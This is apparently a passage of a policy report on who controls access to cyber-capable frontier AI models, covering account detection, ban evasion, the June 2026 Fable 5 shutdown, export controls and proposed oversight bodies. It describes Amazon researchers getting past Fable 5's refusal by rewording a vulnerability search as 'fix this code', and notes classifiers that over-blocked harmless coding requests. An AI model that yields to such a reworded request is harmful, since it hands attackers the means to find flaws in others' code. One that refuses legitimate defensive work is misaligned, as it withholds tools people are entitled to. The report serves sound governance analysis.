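The group caused no known harm, but its good behaviour made it harder to find, because a classifier looking for attacks has nothing to flag when people use a hacking model for ordinary tasks. The vetting of partners worked as intended, since the contractor was supposed to have access, but the check on which people were using that access failed. A careful attacker with the same login could have used the model for two weeks, while almost no defenders could get access to it.

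Other criminals have since tried to reach restricted models through companies that work with AI developers. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed.

### What happens after a ban

Closing an account helps only until the user opens another. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research into making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and resist immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced it to the platform for biologists in blocked countries, banned all the accounts they could find and warned other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days, and the research continued. (Anthropic doesn't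 claim that the scientists intended harm.)

After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba's traffic moved just as quickly to a second pool. In August, OpenAI tried to prevent a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, from switching accounts in this way. It banned the operation's accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

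Banning malicious accounts does less to restrict access when their owners can quickly open new ones. Suppose a provider takes 20 days to find a malicious account and its owner takes 5 days to open another. The owner then has access 80% of the time, even though the provider catches every account. If the provider finds accounts in 10 days, the figure falls to 67%. If it still takes 20 days but identity checks make a new account take 20 days to set up, the figure falls to 50%. Detection and identity checks therefore work better together.

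Users who can't return may switch to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards succeeded, as Anthropic says, but the copying continued with the other models.

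### Why there is no detection rate

Somebody caught the user in all these cases, so they show that detection sometimes works but not how often. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can tell from the list of banned accounts what share of the malicious accounts Anthropic caught. If it caught 80%, it missed about 200, and if it caught 8%, it missed more than 9,500.

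Case counts are also a poor measure of how well providers detect malicious accounts. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A network may contain many accounts, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 832 accounts. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean better detection or more crime. The companies also choose which cases to describe, and Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel ones. These may be more sophisticated than the average case it catches, but they still can't represent the cases it misses.

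The absence of detected cases is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between their release and August 2026. Its classifiers may have led attackers to use weaker models, as apparently happened with Zhipu. Fable and Mythos had also been available for less time than the weaker models. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, because the most skilled attackers, who have the most use for Fable and Mythos, are the hardest to detect.

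The most direct way to measure detection would be for an outside group to open accounts that imitate malicious users and count how many the provider finds. These accounts would target only test networks, so that nobody gets hurt, and the provider's investigators must not know which accounts are tests. If the provider closed 120 of 200 test accounts within 30 days, the detection rate would be 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. The group should also record how much each account achieved before it was banned, and include some accounts that imitate honest penetration testers to measure wrongful bans.

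This method is limited because testers can imitate only the attackers they know about. A state intelligence service may also be more patient than any tester with a budget and a deadline. The measured detection rate would therefore apply only to the behaviours tested, and would probably overstate how often providers detect the most capable attackers.

Providers could also estimate how many malicious operations they miss by comparing their findings, because attackers often use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did so. Suppose that, among operations using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, OpenAI finds 40, Anthropic finds 30, and both find 12. OpenAI has then found 12 of Anthropic's 30, or 40%. If those 30 are typical, OpenAI's 40 are about 40% of the total, so there are about 100 operations, and both companies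 have missed about 42 of them.

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, and it fails if the two lists aren't independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share what they learn with other companies, which is sensible but puts more cases on both lists. If tip-offs raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimated total would fall to 50, and the companies would wrongly conclude that they had missed only 4. Both companies also find careless attackers easily, which has the same effect. The companies would need to record who found each case first, and include a case on a company's list only if that company found it independently.

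Providers could use evidence from successful attacks to estimate how often they fail to detect the accounts involved. Investigators who examine a break-in sometimes recover the attacker's files, which may show which AI model the attacker used and when. The provider could then check whether it had flagged the account before the break-in. If it had flagged 15 of 50 such accounts, its detection rate for successful attacks would be 30%. This rate would understate how well detection works overall because it would leave out attacks that the provider prevented. It would also leave out attackers who left no trace of the model.

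Data deletion could make it harder to check whether a provider detected an attacker's account. Companies often discover a break-in months afterwards, when a provider that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days no longer has them. The provider could still take part in such a check if it kept a short record of which accounts it had flagged and when, without the conversations.

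## Who should set the rules: companies, governments or outside bodies

Nobody outside an AI company can check how many attackers it misses or how many honest applicants it turns away. Even so, for most of 2026 the companies made nearly all the decisions about access, including which capabilities to restrict and what evidence applicants had to send. The US government overrode one company for 18 days in June, and has since helped choose who gets some of the strongest models. Members of Congress want to give the government formal powers, while some security experts would prefer published rules that neither a company nor an official could change at will.

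### Leaving it to the companies

Companies know the most about their own models and can act quickly. A developer has test results before anyone else, sees how customers use the model, and can tighten its safeguards without asking permission. A regulator that has to publish a draft rule and collect comments might need a year, and by then an open-weight model could match the restricted one.

Access to frontier models has become valuable enough to affect which security firms succeed. Axios pointed out in June that these firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. If two firms bid to test a bank's defences and only one has access to Mythos, the bank will probably hire that one. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so some of the firms applying for access are their competitors. A firm that they refuse can't tell whether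 they considered it a risk or wanted to hold back a competitor.

Four employees of Comcast, the US cable company, criticised this arrangement in a piece published by Aspen Digital. They argue that no single developer knows all the equipment that power grids, banks and phone networks use, so a developer that picks partners by itself will leave gaps. They add that organisations left out have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. Comcast runs a communications network and would gain from a scheme that gave such networks early access, but some evidence supports the point about gaps. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that the launch partners for Project Glasswing were all US technology or financial firms.

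### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, was reportedly pushing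 for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request, summarised it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues", but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws in someone else's code.

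Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the report, including its one exploit demonstration, so the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. Moussouris doesn't consider it a bypass, because defenders must be able to ask for repairs. That seems right, but the report exposed a contradiction in Anthropic's policy. Fable 5's safeguards blocked users from searching for flaws but let them ask for repairs, which require the same search.

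On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and it did not comply.

A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had shut out all users by about 10 p.m.

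### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

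The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often clashed with the company, said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic said that the bypass was minor and that a general standard of recalling models over such bypasses would stop every developer from releasing anything.

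Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI considered even Fable 5's original safeguards extremely strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the assessment.

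Security professionals took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which more than 100 people eventually signed. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. "Not uniquely good" was a fair description of the abilities in Amazon's report, but it was less accurate about difficult exploits, where Mythos Preview had clearly led the models available in spring. Moussouris, who signed the letter, had read the report but said her colleagues in the industry had not.

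### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The terms were loose. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

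Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It barely changed the risk of misuse, since attackers could get the same help from other models. Moussouris later complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were stopping defenders.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), written by an export lawyer, gives the best defence of the order. It describes the order as a cautious first step, in which the government stops access at once and settles the technical dispute afterwards. As a hypothetical example of when this makes sense, suppose a shutdown costs legitimate users $20 million a day. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the bypass unlocks the model's most dangerous abilities, in which case attackers would do $300 million of damage a day. The shutdown is justified because the expected damage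 of $30 million a day is greater than the cost to users.

Testers then try the same requests on weaker models, get the same answers, and lower the estimated chance to 1%. The expected damage falls to $3 million a day, and the shutdown should end. If these tests take three days and the shutdown lasts 18, the last 15 days cost $300 million and prevent an expected $45 million of damage. An emergency order that is reasonable on the first day can therefore become wasteful by the end of the week. The government needs a deadline for reviewing its evidence, and the June letter didn't set one.

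### Why nationality is a poor test

Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, the countries Lutnick named, so the order mostly extended the restriction to people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

Checking nationality is also difficult. US export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so a provider would need immigration documents as well as a foreign passport to determine whether someone is covered. Many people also reach a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for every internal tool, automated agent and customer product that might pass a foreign employee's request to the model.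 Anthropic couldn't have done this for them, because it often doesn't know who its customers' users are.

A perfectly enforced rule might still exclude the wrong people. Suppose that 60% of a model's legitimate users and 70% of its malicious ones are foreign, and that half of the malicious foreigners can pass as American by using stolen or borrowed identities. The rule keeps out 35% of the malicious users and 60% of the legitimate ones. (These figures are invented, but any provider with customers around the world would face a similar problem.)

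The government partly abandoned the nationality test. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the trusted partners' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Access then depended on a person's employer. Nationality can still be useful evidence when a provider vets a small team, but it doesn't work as a filter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

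### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Before the letter became public, Lawfare wrote that this gave the order at least a plausible legal basis.

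Others were more doubtful after reading the letter. Mayer Brown said it was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it.

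Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument based on what users receive. Someone who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, so it is unclear what technology Anthropic has released to them. The government could reply that foreign companies copy models by collecting their answers. But the same rules let American firms show foreigners a compiled program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code.

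A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the question may stay open until the government imposes such controls again.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to handle such cases by agreement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design secret tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models score high enough to become "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence.

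Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is a good use of government power because a developer choosing the most influential partners could easily overlook a small water company.

The scheme is less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government also reviews every application for Anthropic's top cyber tier. Officials therefore influence who gets the strongest models, but they have no published standard for making these decisions.

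Unlike a company, a government can use secret intelligence about who is planning attacks and can bind every developer at once. If every developer must apply the same restriction, none can excuse a release by saying that a rival would have released something similar anyway.

Its weaknesses were also visible in June. Two days before the shutdown, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agencies' technology leaders lacked clear instructions for using the model. Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, although Sacks denied any connection. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, relays an unnamed source's suggestion that officials resented Anthropic for consulting Moussouris, whom they saw as a "radical Democrat". One anonymous remark is weak evidence,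 but a company can't rule out such motives when the decision is secret and can't be appealed.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. It may therefore prefer a longer period in which few others have a powerful hacking model.

### Three bills before Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

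| Proposal | Sponsor and stage | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff; introduced | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan; revised version of a July bill | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties |

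Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. This could still be an improvement for developers, because formal approval would at least give them a decision before customers start to depend on a product. In June, Anthropic launched a model after officials had raised no objection, and lost it three days later. However, a formal approval process would delay every release, including those that would have caused no harm.

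How long they wait depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one proposed framework, warns that a release requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every new model. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. This is a good argument for government testing of models, since there are few cases, but it doesn't apply to vetting users, because hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers may want access.

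The bills mainly concern which models developers may release, and a regulator could decide that without deciding who may use the restricted versions. Meanwhile, the White House is moving towards outside checks on developers. Its SI Force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Companies are also trying to influence these laws. In June, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back from the powers the government already has. Hashim is a critic with a clear view, but the episode is a reason not to let developers draft the rules alone, even developers that ask for regulation.

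### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce severe risks, including misuse, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

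Neither the Act nor the code sets criteria for who should pass vetting. A European regulator could therefore fault a developer for giving everyone a dangerous model, but a European hospital couldn't use the Act to demand access to one. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington, European customers lost access and their governments had no power to restore it.

At the end of 2025, the United Kingdom had no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. British law mainly punishes the attacker. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, or to supply a tool believing that someone will probably use it for a break-in. Prosecutors would struggle to use the Act against a developer that had seriously tried to keep criminals out.

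### Five questions for an access framework

The Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital want a public framework, which they call Responsible Advanced Access. They say it should answer five questions but does not need heavy regulation or licensing.

| Question | Their answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose failure would endanger security, the economy or the public, or whose technology could yield useful findings, under published criteria | Anthropic publishes criteria for its cyber tiers; the executive order has none for choosing partners |
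| What must participants do? | Handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share what they learn | Each company sets its own conditions |
| In what order does access expand? | In phases, so that repairs can start before more people get the model | Anthropic moved from about 50 partners to an open application process in six months |
| Who coordinates? | Existing councils that bring together government and industry | The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the lead under the executive order |
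| Who defines the rules? | Explicit terms, with thresholds for misuse and consequences fixed in advance | Companies write the terms; Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls without defining when |

One model for setting these rules is the custom for reporting software flaws. At first, some researchers published flaws without warning, and companies often treated researchers as criminals. Since the late 1980s, researchers and companies have gradually settled on a routine in which the researcher tells the software's maker first and publishes later. Governments then added legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

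The comparison with flaw disclosure is useful, but it makes a voluntary framework for access look more workable than it is. A researcher who has found a flaw can publish it if the maker ignores the report, which gives the maker a reason to cooperate. A defender whom Anthropic refuses access has no such leverage, so the framework would need another way to put pressure on companies, such as a condition in government contracts.

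When a provider publishes its criteria, dishonest applicants learn which documents to forge. The provider can limit the damage by publishing what evidence it requires but keeping its fraud checks secret, as banks do. Published criteria would also help with the complaint about favouritism, since a refused firm could compare its application with an accepted rival's.

### What an appeal would achieve

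Anthropic lets a refused firm reapply after seven days, but its own staff also decide the new application. In a real appeal, someone else would review the case and could overrule them.

Whether appeals are worthwhile depends on who gets refused. Suppose a provider turns down 900 legitimate applicants and 100 malicious ones. An appeals panel then admits 540 of the legitimate applicants (60%) and mistakenly admits 10 of the malicious ones (10%). In the earlier worked example, access is worth $10,000 a year to each legitimate user, and each malicious user adds $200,000 in expected harm. At those values, the appeals produce $5.4 million in benefits and $2 million in expected harm.

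If only half of those refused were legitimate, the same panel would admit 300 legitimate applicants, with a benefit of $3 million, and 50 malicious ones, with a harm of $10 million. An appeals panel therefore helps most where crude vetting has refused many legitimate applicants, and a provider should review a sample of its refusals before setting one up. The panel could also limit the harm by starting successful applicants on a lower tier and monitoring how they use it.

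Appeals against a ban need different rules because a provider that explains exactly how it detected an account teaches attackers how to avoid detection. The provider could instead show the evidence to a security-cleared reviewer and give the user only a summary, but then the user couldn't respond to the specific evidence.

### Independent accreditation

An outside body could also vet applicants. It would check an applicant once, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all accept the result. A small firm would avoid three sets of paperwork, and no developer could block a competitor by delaying its application. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies to some extent when it accepts CREST accreditation.

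If a shared accreditor wrongly approves an attacker, the attacker gets access to every provider's models, and no provider has a reason to check again. Separate vetting limits each mistake to one provider, but it is less safe than it sounds because an attacker rejected by one provider can try the next. If three providers each wrongly approve 2% of malicious applicants, the attacker has three chances to be approved.

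Accreditors may also be lenient if applicants pay them and can choose between them. Credit-rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent checks on AI, told Capitol Releases that verifiers should compete but be "accountable for real-world outcomes". He was talking about checks on AI developers, but accreditors of users need the same accountability. A regulator could suspend accreditors whose approved users misuse models unusually often. This penalty would work slowly, because serious misuse is rare and providers don't catch all of it.

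### Dividing up the decisions

Restricting access involves several decisions that require different knowledge, so one body doesn't have to make them all. A government is best placed to decide which capabilities are too dangerous for general release, because the public bears the harm and the rule has to bind every developer. Developers should run the classifiers and look for malicious accounts, since only they see the traffic. An independent body is the best choice to accredit users and hear appeals, because developers and governments both have reasons to favour some applicants over others.

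The signers of the June letter asked for regulation with scientific evaluations, democratic rule-making, time for companies to fix problems, and no more force than safety requires. A government could meet these conditions and keep an emergency power, as long as each order expired after a few days unless officials showed their evidence to an independent reviewer.

Officials could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 under such a rule, but they would have had to explain within days what the model could do that others couldn't. The reviewer could then have given Amazon's requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and compared its answers with Fable 5's.
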